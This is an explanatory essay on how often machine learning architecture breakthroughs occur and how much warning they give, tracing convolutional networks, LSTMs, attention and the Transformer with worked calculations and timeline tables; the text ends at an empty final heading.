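# How often architectural breakthroughs arrive in machine learning, and how much warning they give

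## What counts as an architecture breakthrough

An architecture breakthrough is a new neural network design that displaces the leading method in at least one major field and stays ahead for years. Most of machine learning's successes since about 2012 rest on neural networks, and a handful of designs account for much of that history: convolutional networks for images, the LSTM (long short-term memory) for speech and text, the Transformer for text and later for much else, and diffusion models for generating pictures. The choice of which designs to count, and from which date, heavily affects estimates of how often breakthroughs arrive, how much difference each one makes and how early anyone could have spotted it.

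### Networks, training and loss

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer. After many layers, the network produces an output, such as a probability for every possible next word.

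A network's architecture is its fixed structure, meaning the operations it applies and how information flows between its parts. In a convolutional network, the same small grid of weights slides over every patch of an image. An LSTM reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward. Attention, the central operation of the Transformer, lets each word draw directly on the other words in view.

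Training sets a model's weights. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the short training loop for a language model. The weights start as random numbers. The model predicts each next piece of a text, a formula scores how wrong the predictions were, and an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the true text more likely. The loop then repeats on more text. Labs call this stage pretraining, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence it produces.

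Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting text it did not train on. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss for that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of one in four gives 1.39 and one in two gives 0.69. The pretraining loss is the average over all the words in the test text, and lower is better. Some charts label it log-perplexity.

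Compute is the number of additions and multiplications that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for Transformers is to multiply the number of weights by the number of words or word pieces in the training text, and then by six. Training a small model with a billion weights on 20 billion word pieces therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, data or model size grows. One common form is

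$$L(C) = E + A \cdot C^{-\alpha}$$

where C is compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes (nobody can predict text perfectly), and A and α are numbers that researchers fit to a set of training runs. Take some invented values: E is 1.5, α is 0.1, and the removable part of the loss is 1.0 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Ten times the compute multiplies the removable part by 0.79, so the loss falls from 2.50 to 2.29. Another factor of ten brings it to 2.13.

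Each curve holds for one architecture and one way of training it. A better architecture might lower A, which moves the whole curve down, or raise α, which makes the curve steeper, so that the advantage grows with compute. If a new design reached a loss of 2.29 with 10²⁰ FLOP, the old one would need ten times as much compute to match it. Researchers call that ratio the compute-equivalent gain.

### Architecture and the other sources of progress

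A lot of progress in machine learning doesn't change the architecture. Adam, for example, is a 2014 optimizer, which is a rule for using prediction errors to adjust a network's weights. It gives each weight its own step size, and it works on convolutional networks, LSTMs and Transformers.

Better data can also improve results without a change in architecture, as when a lab filters junk out of its web text and trains the same network on what remains. In a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, one contributor suggests that better data may explain most of what people call algorithmic progress. If so, a casual reader of the record would credit architectures with gains that came from data.

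Hardware gains can be very large without any new idea about networks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power shipped doubled. The average chip in the later batch was therefore about a fifth more powerful.

Advances can also come from training methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a checker or a person scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Labs used this to turn Transformers into "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A lab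 could therefore make a big advance in reinforcement learning that appears in neither its loss curve nor a count of architecture breakthroughs.

In practice, an architecture's contribution is hard to separate from other sources of progress, such as hardware. The Transformer processes all the words of a training text in parallel, which suits modern chips, so some of its success is due to the hardware. The cleanest way to isolate an architecture's contribution is to train the old and new designs on the same data with the same compute, tuning each one properly. For most historical cases, nobody ran this comparison at the time.

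Diffusion is a borderline case. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and it generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up over many steps. This is largely a method for training and using a network. The image models that made diffusion famous applied it to a type of convolutional network that had existed for years, so a strict count of architectures would exclude it. A looser count could include it because the network works repeatedly on its own output, which changes how information flows, and because diffusion displaced the previous leader in image generation. The usual list has only about four names, so including or excluding diffusion changes the count by about a quarter.

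### Displacement as the test

Displacement is a crude test, but people can check it by comparing what the leading systems in a field used before and after. Novelty and elegance are more a matter of taste. A size threshold, such as "at least a tenfold compute-equivalent gain", would be more exact, but it needs measurements that exist for few of the older designs. It would also make every breakthrough large by definition, when we would like to find out whether that is true.

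The displacement test excludes many useful changes. Raschka compares GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with leading open models from 2024 and 2025 and finds them surprisingly similar in structure. Developers had replaced the method for tracking word order, largely moved to a more efficient form of attention, and swapped the simple function inside each layer for a more efficient one. If we counted every design change that most leading models adopted as a breakthrough, there would be at least three in those six years, or one every two years. Under the displacement test there were none, because all these models are still Transformers.

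Hybrids are harder to classify. Raschka also keeps a gallery of recent language models, and one group in it combines standard attention with recurrent or "linear attention" layers, which avoid comparing every word with every other. If a model with three such layers for each layer of standard attention took the lead across all language tasks, whether the Transformer had lost its place would depend on how the question was worded, and forecasters have already worded it differently. The machine learning researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle have a bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will hold the lead in most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027, which Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* mirrors as a prediction market. The forecasting site Metaculus has used both "transformer derived architectures" (*Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art*, 2020) and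 "transformer models" (*Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art*, 2024). The hybrid is pretty clearly derived from the Transformer and probably Transformer-like, but it is unclear whether it counts as a Transformer.

Two other parts of the definition affect the count. The first is "major field". Someone who treats image recognition as one field will find fewer breakthroughs than someone who separates medical scans, faces and satellite pictures. The second is "keeps that place for years", which delays confirmation. If the minimum is three years, a design that took the lead in 2025 cannot count before 2028, so any list will show fewer recent breakthroughs than there really were.

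### Three dates for one advance

Every breakthrough has at least three dates. The invention date is when someone first published the core idea. The demonstration date is when the idea first clearly beat the leading method on a task others cared about. The adoption date is when most leading systems in a field used it. Warning time is the period between the first sign an informed observer could have acted on and the adoption date.

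An invented example shows how much the choice matters. The leading method for transcribing speech has an error rate that falls by one percentage point a year, reaching 20% in 2012. In 2001 a researcher publishes a different design, the "relay network", which gets 42% of words wrong. By 2009 a small group has cut its error rate to 26%, compared with 23% for the leading method. In 2012 a relay network reaches 15% and wins the field's main competition, and by 2015 most leading systems use one.

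| Date | Years until adoption | How the change looks |
|---|---|---|
| Invention, 2001 | 14 | The relay network's own error falls from 42% to 15% over eleven years, about 2.5 points a year |
| Demonstration, 2012 | 3 | The record stands at 15% where the trend pointed to 20%, so five years of progress arrive at once |
| Adoption, 2015 | 0 | The typical system in use goes from 21% to 15% between 2012 and 2015, twice the old pace but with no jump |

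All three rows describe the same events. Someone who follows competition records will remember a shock, a customer who buys transcription software will remember a few years of improvement, and the inventor will remember years of hard work.

The warning time is just as hard to define. It is fourteen years if counted from the first publication, but hardly anyone could have used all fourteen, because perhaps forty other new designs came out around 2001 and nothing yet marked this one as special. In 2009 the relay network's error was falling by two points a year and the leader's by one, so an observer could have predicted that the three-point gap would close in about three years. That observer would have had six years of warning and been right about the date of the crossing, but would not have foreseen the size of the lead. Even then, a few rival designs may have looked equally promising and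 later stalled, and a fair test of any warning sign has to include these false alarms. By 2012 most of the doubt was gone, but only three years of warning remained. Earlier warnings usually bring more false alarms, so a figure for warning time means little without the probability, at that point, that the design would succeed.

### Frequency, size and visibility

People who argue about whether AI progress comes in breakthroughs are often arguing about different questions. One is frequency, the number of architecture breakthroughs per year or decade in a stated set of fields. Another is size and suddenness, or how much a new design improves performance and whether the improvement comes in one step or over several years. The third is visibility, or how much an informed observer could have known beforehand.

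The three can occur in any combination. A field might change its leading architecture every four years but gain only a few percent each time, and a forecaster could almost ignore such frequent breakthroughs. The relay network was large by the standards of its field, yet its approach was on public record for years. A design that a company develops in secret could be modest in size and still surprise everybody outside. Planners should worry most about breakthroughs that are large, sudden and invisible, and a high count of past breakthroughs is not evidence that this kind will occur.

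Frequency, size and visibility also need different evidence. Measuring frequency requires a list of cases and a span of years, and measuring size requires performance measurements from before and after. Visibility is the hardest to measure because it requires a record of what people could see at the time, including the promising designs that went nowhere. Histories of the field rarely include that record. Anyone who reads backwards from the Transformer can easily find its forerunners, and just as easily believe they were obvious at the time.

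Forecasters need the answers to decide how far to trust an extrapolation. Caputo (2025) notes that scaling laws have let regulators roughly predict what a new model will be able to do from the resources that go into it, and so prepare for the risks. This works while the architecture stays the same. If a new one takes over, the old curve may understate what the next model can do, by a wide margin if the new curve is steeper. How much warning breakthroughs give matters as much as how often they arrive. Suppose they arrived at random, on average once every eight years. The chance of at least one adoption in the next three years would be about 31%. But if adoption had always come at least four years after a clear sign, and there were no such sign today, a sensible estimate would be much lower. People who build safety methods have a more practical problem, because some of their tools fit only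 one kind of model. A method that traces how information moves through attention layers can't be used on a network without them, and monitoring that relies on a model's written reasoning fails if a later design reasons internally. If a replacement tool takes three years to develop and the warning comes only one year ahead, developers have to start before anyone knows which architecture will be adopted, or the new models will go into use without the tool.

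## The slow adoption of convolutional networks and LSTMs

Convolutional networks took about 33 years to go from first publication to general use in image recognition, and the LSTM took 19 years to reach Google's translation service. Most of that time was of little use to forecasters as warning, because for years there was little evidence that either design was better than its rivals. Once the evidence was strong, the switch took only a year or two.

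### A small filter shared across an image

A filter is a small grid of weights that a convolutional network slides over an image. With a five-by-five filter, the network starts at the top left corner, multiplies each of the 25 pixels under the filter by the matching weight, and adds the products to get one number. It then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image. The results form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image contains the pattern the filter responds to, such as a short vertical stroke. The network learns these patterns in training, so nobody has to choose them by hand.

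Sharing one filter across the image greatly reduces the number of weights a network needs. The postcode-reading network in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) had four filters in its first layer. Each filter produced a map of 576 numbers by applying the same 26 weights (25 for the square and one constant) at every position. With separate weights for each position, one map would have needed 14,976 weights, or about 452,000 if each position had also drawn on all 784 points of the input grid. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 independent weights. Le Cun and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 training images, so a network with far more independent weights would have fitted the quirks of those images and done badly on new ones.

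After each filtering layer, the network averages small blocks of the map, which makes it less sensitive to exactly where a stroke falls. Later layers apply new filters to these coarser maps, combining strokes into corners and loops, and eventually into digits.

### From the neocognitron to cheque reading

Fukushima published the core idea of convolutional networks in *Neocognitron* (1980), while working at the research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. The neocognitron arranged its artificial cells in planes, and all the cells in a plane had the same pattern of input connections, shifted to different positions. A second kind of cell responded if any cell in a small neighbourhood did, which made the network tolerant of small shifts. Fukushima modelled this on the visual system of animals. The network learned without labels. For each pattern shown, the training procedure strengthened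 the connections of the most active cells and copied the change to the other cells in their planes.

Le Cun and colleagues acknowledged the resemblance but trained their network with backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to find how each weight contributed to it. Training took three days on a workstation. The network misread 3.4% of the test digits, which the team judged to be about the state of the art. The invention dates to 1980 if sharing filters across an image is enough, but to 1989 if backpropagation is also required, which shortens the wait by nine years.

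Convolutional networks were in commercial use by 1998, when *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a system that read several million cheques a day. They would count as a breakthrough of the 1990s if document reading were a major field and most of its leading systems had used them. One successful product doesn't establish that, and the rest of computer vision did not adopt them at the time.

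The next decade gave outsiders little reason to reconsider. In 2003, the best convolutional network had an error rate of 0.40% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In January 2011, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported 0.35%. To anyone following that benchmark, convolutional networks would have looked like a mature technique with only small gains left.

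More importantly, Cireşan and colleagues reported in 2011 that their flexible code for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that draw video games, could train large convolutional networks in days instead of months. Their networks also set records on two sets of small object pictures. That summer, a group of their networks won a contest on recognising traffic signs. It got 0.56% of the signs wrong, compared with 1.19% for human test subjects. The best non-neural method made six times as many errors as the winner (Schmidhuber, 2014, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*). By February 2012, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber had cut the error on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny colour photographs, from 19.5% in the 2011 report to 11.2% (*Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, 2012).

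### How large AlexNet's jump was

ImageNet is a collection of millions of labelled photographs. In its annual contest, which began in 2010, programs sorted pictures into 1,000 categories, and a program made an error if the right label was not among its five guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) gives the winning error rates as 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. Both winners fed hand-designed descriptions of image patches into a conventional classifier.

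In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Many accounts give 15.3%, but that figure comes from a version that was also trained on extra ImageNet pictures, so 16.4% is the fairer comparison with the other entries.

The size of AlexNet's jump depends on the scale used to measure error. On the plain error rate, the trend was 2.4 points a year and the 2012 improvement was 9.4 points, or 3.9 years of progress at that rate. One year of progress was expected anyway, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of the trend. But going from 50% to 49% is easier than going from 2% to 1%, so a straight line on the error rate is a poor estimate of normal progress. The other two rows of the table use scales that account for this.

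| Scale | Change, 2010 to 2011 | Change, 2011 to 2012 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Down 2.4 points | Down 9.4 points | 2.9 |
| Logarithm of the error rate | Error cut by 8.5% | Error cut by 36.4% | 4.1 |
| Images per mistake | Up 0.33 | Up 2.22 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reaches the same answers, rounded to three, four and six years, and warns that the earlier trend covers only two contests. That warning deserves a lot of weight, because the best conventional entry of 2012 did slightly worse than the winner of 2011. Over three contests, the older methods therefore improved by an average of only one point a year. On that trend, the 9.8-point gap between AlexNet and the runner-up equalled almost ten years of progress, so adding one data point more than triples the estimate.

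AlexNet also changed the rate of progress. The winning error fell by another 29% in 2013 and 43% in 2014, compared with 8.5% in the year before AlexNet entered. A forecaster who treated 2012 as a one-off and expected a return to the old rate would have predicted a winning error of about 12.6% for 2015. The actual figure was 3.57%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

Image recognition adopted deep convolutional networks only one year after their 2012 demonstration, if 2013 is taken as the adoption date. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the vast majority of entries in the 2013 ImageNet contest used them, as did almost all teams in 2014. The 2013 contest also drew 24 teams, compared with 21 for the three earlier contests combined.

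### What an observer could have seen in 2008 and 2011

In 2008, five years before the field adopted convolutional networks, the evidence for them came from work on cheques, digits, faces and toy objects. ImageNet did not exist yet. A few groups had run convolutional networks on GPUs, but this was awkward. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan et al., 2010) explains that until 2007 programmers had to express any calculation as a set of graphics operations. An observer in 2008 could have noticed that this obstacle had just gone away, but would have needed unusual confidence to conclude that convolutional networks would take over the field in five years.

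Most specialists thought they would not. People joked at the time that putting "neural networks" in a paper's title lowered its chances at NIPS, the field's main conference. In lecture slides from July 2010, LeCun (2010) complained that machine learning researchers oscillated "between defeatism and denial". Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that even around 2012, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

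By the end of 2011, two years before adoption, the evidence was much better. Convolutional networks had beaten people at reading traffic signs, the GPU code worked, and a public contest on 1.2 million photographs was open to entries. Sceptics still had a reasonable case. The traffic-sign test was narrow, with only 43 categories and small, cropped pictures. Vision researchers considered MNIST and CIFAR-10 toy problems and wanted to see results on realistic photographs. Sceptics might also have pointed to MIT's entry in the 2010 ImageNet contest, codenamed Hminmax. Its name and team suggest it was a relative of the neocognitron with fixed filters, and it got 54.4% wrong, nearly twice the winner's error.

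A good forecaster in late 2011 could have given convolutional networks a serious chance of winning ImageNet soon. The size of the win was harder to predict. In the traffic-sign contest, non-neural methods had six times the error of convolutional networks, but on ImageNet the runner-up had only 1.6 times AlexNet's error.

### A memory cell that preserves the training signal

Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time, applying the same weights at every step to the new item and to their own previous output. If a network makes a mistake at word 51 because it has lost information from word 1, backpropagation has to carry the error signal back through 50 steps, multiplying it by some factor at each one. A factor of 0.9 leaves about 0.5% of the signal, while a factor of 1.1 makes it grow more than a hundredfold, and training becomes unstable. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in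 a 1991 diploma thesis in Munich, and in 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, which solved it.

Each LSTM unit has a memory cell, which stores a number and changes it mainly by addition. In the version that became standard,

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

Here c is the stored number at step t, g is the new information on offer and h is the unit's output. The other three quantities are gates, which take values between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the current item and its own previous output. At each step:

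- The forget gate, f, sets how much of the old memory to keep.
- The input gate, i, sets how much of the new information to add.
- The output gate, o, sets how much of the memory to pass on.

An LSTM processing "the keys that I left in the car" could store that the subject is plural, close its input gate during "that I left in the car", and then use the stored value to choose "are" over "is".

The 1997 design had no forget gate, which is equivalent to fixing f at 1, so the error signal could travel back along the cell through 50 or 500 steps without shrinking. But nothing could reset the cell, so its stored number kept growing on long streams of text or sound. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added the forget gate around 2000. With f at 0.99, about 61% of the signal remains after 50 steps.

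### From handwriting to Google's translation system

Alex Graves and colleagues achieved the LSTM's first well-known wins in 2009, in three connected-handwriting contests at a document-analysis conference. Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, counts eight pattern-recognition contests that the same Swiss group won between 2009 and 2012, using convolutional networks instead of LSTMs for images. But handwriting was a small field, and few people outside it had to respond.

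Speech recognition was a more valuable application. In 2013 Graves, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and Geoffrey Hinton reported that a deep LSTM network got 17.7% of phonemes wrong on TIMIT, a standard set of recorded sentences, which was the best result at the time. They acknowledged that recurrent networks had been disappointing in speech recognition and that ordinary deep networks had done better, which sceptics could have cited. Google announced in 2015 that it had moved its voice search to LSTMs.

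In 2014, Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le built a translation system that used one LSTM to turn an English sentence into a list of numbers and another to turn those numbers into French. It scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A standard phrase-based system, which stitches together translated fragments, scored 33.3, but the best system on the same test scored 37.0. Within months, Sutskever, Le and other colleagues added a way to handle rare words and reached 37.5. In 2016 Google described a translation system with eight LSTM layers to read a sentence and eight to write its translation. Human raters judged that it made about 60% fewer errors than the company's phrase-based system, which Google began to replace that year. Other leading groups used the gated recurrent unit, a simplified version of the LSTM cell, so 2016 is the adoption date for a family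 of designs rather than for the LSTM alone. The Transformer displaced that family within a few years.

In 2011, five years before translation researchers adopted the LSTM, an observer could have known that it had won handwriting recognition contests and that there was a sound theoretical reason for it to do well on long sequences. But no LSTM translation system was competitive yet. By the end of 2014, one had just passed the best rival system by half a point. This was much weaker evidence than AlexNet's lead, but translation researchers switched almost as quickly as vision researchers had.

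| Design and field | Invention | Demonstration | Adoption | Years from invention to demonstration | Years from demonstration to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, photographs | 1980 | 2012 | 2013 | 32 | 1 |
| LSTM, speech | 1997 | 2013 | About 2015 | 16 | 2 |
| LSTM, translation | 1997 | 2014 | 2016 | 17 | 2 |

Almost all the delay came before the demonstration, so a planner who waited for a clear win in the field that mattered would have had one or two years to prepare. Success in a smaller field gave more notice. The traffic-sign contest came two years before adoption in image recognition, and the handwriting contests came six or seven years before adoption in speech and translation. Three rows drawn from two designs are too few for an average, but they show that the useful warning can be short even when the gap between invention and adoption is long.

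### Did the ideas wait for data?

One explanation for the long delays is that the ideas were fine but there wasn't enough data to train on. Wissner-Gross (2016), in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, compared the dates of six famous AI advances with those of their main algorithms and datasets. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 with a 14-year-old algorithm and a six-year-old collection of grandmaster games. Google's GoogLeNet approached human performance on ImageNet in 2014 with a 25-year-old algorithm and a four-year-old dataset. On average, the six advances came about 18 years after the algorithm and less than three years after the dataset.

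AlexNet fits the pattern well. It had 60 million weights, while earlier sets of labelled images mostly held tens of thousands of examples. Even with 1.2 million training images, the Toronto team had to work to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones.

The comparison is weaker evidence for a general law than it looks. Wissner-Gross chose advances that succeeded, so the list leaves out large datasets that produced no advance. People also tend to build a dataset when they think a task is nearly solvable, and a record on ImageNet could not have been set before ImageNet existed. The algorithm dates also depend on which version of a method is counted, because each advance used a variant of the old one. GoogLeNet's algorithm was two years old if dated from AlexNet, but 34 if dated from the neocognitron.

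Some of the results in this history also came from old datasets, so something other than the data had delayed them. MNIST dates from 1998, and Cireşan and colleagues set their records on it more than a decade later. TIMIT was about 20 years old when an LSTM set the record on it.

### Did they wait for hardware?

The most obvious explanation for the delay is hardware. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep neural networks. Training them consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Ordinary processors had to fetch those numbers from memory through a narrow channel, while GPUs could do many simple multiplications at once. The software was also a poor fit, because until the 1990s AI researchers mostly worked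 in LISP and Prolog, which suit logical rules but make neural networks awkward to write.

AlexNet could not practically have been trained in 1991, however much interest there was in neural networks. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it for five to six days on two GPUs, or about 11 GPU-days. In their 2012 report, Cireşan and colleagues estimated that GPU code ran 50 to 100 times faster than ordinary code on a standard computer, and that a 2011 computer was over 60,000 times faster than a 1991 one. At those rates, training AlexNet would have taken roughly one and a half to three years on a single 2011 processor, and at least 90,000 years on a 1991 machine.

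The same numbers allow a rough estimate of how many years GPUs saved. A 60,000-fold gain in 20 years means that speed doubled about every 15 months, so ordinary processors would have needed another seven or eight years to match the GPUs of 2011. Hooker gives a much slower figure, a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, and at that rate it would have taken 17 to 20 years. A rich organisation could have avoided some of that wait by buying more processors. In 2012 Google trained a network to recognise cats on 16,000 processor cores, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. With GPUs, a small university group could afford to train large networks.

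The lottery part of the argument is harder to test. To show that convolutional networks won because of the hardware and not on merit, we would need to know how rival methods would have done on chips designed for them, which Hooker admits is hard to model. Rival methods could also use GPUs. A University of Amsterdam team used a GPU to train the conventional classifier that won ImageNet's 2011 contest on locating objects.

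The LSTM fits the theory poorly. It became the leading method in speech and translation even though it has to finish one step of a sequence before it can start the next, which makes poor use of chips that work best on many calculations at once. GPUs clearly helped, since the big LSTMs of 2014 were trained on them, but a design can become the leading method without being the best match for the hardware.

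*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers should write algorithms and software for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build them. Cireşan's group and the Toronto team each wrote their own GPU code for convolution. Successful designs may now shape the chips, which is more worrying for forecasters. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for Transformers could hold back alternatives such as diffusion models for text, even if those alternatives would be better in the long run.

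Data and hardware don't fully explain the delay. AlexNet also needed some newer training methods, including a simpler function inside each layer, which made training several times faster, and dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step to reduce overfitting. Someone also had to try the approach. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) records that nobody entered a deep learning model in the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011, and that AlexNet was the only one in 2012. During those first two years, the photographs were public and ordinary shops sold GPUs. Anyone following the contest results would have seen no sign of convolutional networks until they won.

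## The faster adoption of attention, the Transformer and diffusion

Attention took four years to get from first publication to general use in machine translation, where it became the core of the Transformer. Diffusion took seven years to reach general use in image generation. Convolutional networks had taken 33 years and the LSTM 19. Almost all of the difference comes from the years before each design's first clear win, because each spread within a year or two of that win.

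### Attention as a weighted lookup

The first neural translation systems compressed the whole source sentence into a single list of numbers, so fifty words had to fit into the same space as five. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept a separate list for every source word. Their network used a method called attention: before writing each word of the translation, it scored the relevance of every source word, turned the scores into weights that add up to one, and took a weighted average of the lists.

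In the Transformer's version, the network calculates three lists of numbers for each word. The query stands for the information that would help to interpret the word, the key is what other words' queries are compared with, and the value is the information the word passes on. With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into tables Q, K and V, the formula is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

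Here d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ contains a match score for every pair of words, found by multiplying one word's query and the other's key entry by entry and adding the results. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives the weights.

In this example with invented numbers, the network is updating "her" in the words "Ann lost her", from a sentence about lost keys. The query vector for "her" is (2, 1, 0, 0). Each key vector has four entries, so the network divides the scores by 2, the square root of four.

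| Word | Key | Match score | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| lost | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 10) |
| her | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (2, 2) |

The weighted sum of the values is (7.1, 1.4), so the new representation of "her" comes mostly from "Ann". Without the division by 2, the weight on "Ann" would have been 0.87. Longer keys tend to produce larger scores, and without scaling, nearly all the weight can go to one word, which leaves almost no error signal to learn from.

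An LSTM carries information between distant words one step at a time. Attention connects them directly, and a chip can process all the words of a training sentence at once. But the number of match scores grows with the square of the sentence's length, from 2,500 for fifty words to 25 million for five thousand. Attention also ignores word order, so "dog bites man" would look the same as "man bites dog" unless the designers added a signal for each word's position.

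### From an addition to a replacement

The 2014 results showed that attention greatly improved recurrent networks, but not that it could beat the best translation systems. The network that Bahdanau and colleagues built with attention scored 26.75 on BLEU, compared with 17.82 for a similar network without it, and the gap was widest on long sentences. Longer training raised the score to 28.45, but the standard phrase-based system scored 33.3. The new network beat that system only on sentences without unusual words, by 36.15 to 35.63, because its vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language.

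Kyunghyun Cho recalls in SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* that Dzmitry Bahdanau, then an intern, came in one morning and described the idea of attention on paper, and that he sensed at once it would work. This is weak evidence of foresight, because people remember their successful hunches better than their failed ones. But other researchers quickly adopted attention as an addition to recurrent networks, though hardly anyone proposed removing the LSTM. Google's 2016 translation system, for example, used attention to connect its two stacks of LSTM layers.

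Two papers in 2016 moved in that direction. In January, Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata published *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading*, in which the words of a single sentence attend to each other, a method researchers now call self-attention. Cheng and colleagues put it inside an LSTM and matched or beat the best results on three tasks. They also pointed out that other types of network could use it.

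In June, *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström et al., 2016) dropped the LSTM entirely. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The paper's simplest network got 86.3% right with 382,000 weights, the same score as Cheng and colleagues' LSTM, which had 3.4 million. Adding self-attention raised the score to 86.8%.

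This was the first good sign that attention could work alone, but there were sound reasons to discount it. Matching words between two sentences solves much of this task, and the simplest version of the network had no information about word order. Both versions wrongly labelled "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog" as following from a sentence about horses pulling a carriage. A translation system has to avoid that kind of mistake. Parikh and colleagues limited their conclusion to the task they had tested.

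Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the four researchers on that paper, wanted to try self-attention on much larger problems. He later recalled that the other three preferred to apply their existing work in Google's products, and that his father, a well-known computational linguist, was doubtful. Uszkoreit found new collaborators. By their account, their translation model only matched the LSTM at first, and outperformed it after Noam Shazeer joined in 2017 and rewrote the code. Even the inventors therefore had strong evidence for only a few months before they published.

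### What was new in the Transformer

In June 2017, *Attention Is All You Need*, by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, presented the Transformer, a translation system with no recurrence or convolution. It scored 28.4 BLEU from English to German, compared with 26.03 for the best earlier single model and 26.36 for the best earlier ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models. A smaller Transformer reached 27.3 after twelve hours of training on eight chips, using 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a twenty-third of what the ensemble had needed.

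The French result was less one-sided. The Transformer scored 41.0, compared with 40.56 for the best earlier single model and 41.29 for the best ensemble. It used about a fifth of the single model's compute and a fiftieth of the ensemble's. Judged by score alone, it was a small step forward, but the reduction in compute was much larger.

Most of the parts were already in print:

- Attention between the source sentence and the translation dates from 2014.
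- Self-attention and attention without recurrence both date from 2016.
- Residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, came from image recognition in 2015.
- Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, appeared in 2016.
- Position signals had appeared in a convolutional translation system a month earlier.

The new parts were the division by √d, a position signal made of fixed waves, and "multi-head" attention, which runs several smaller lookups side by side so that each can pick up different relationships. The larger novelty was building a whole, working translation system from these parts.

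In the NIPS 2017 reviews of *Attention is All you Need*, the first reviewer found none of the techniques "strikingly novel in themselves" but called the combination a major achievement and expected it to affect language research almost instantly. The reviewer reported that the paper was already "the talk of the community" and that many people were trying to reproduce it. The reviewer had also reimplemented the system and warned that training seemed to fail without the right schedule of step sizes. The second reviewer wanted a separate test on long sentences, where the design was supposed to have its main advantage.

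Specialists in translation saw the importance of the Transformer within months. Opinion elsewhere was mixed. A Google colleague told one of the inventors that it probably wouldn't work, and members of the team recall that senior management treated it as one interesting project among many. At OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever suggested soon after publication that Alec Radford work with the Transformer, which led to GPT.

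### How quickly the Transformer spread

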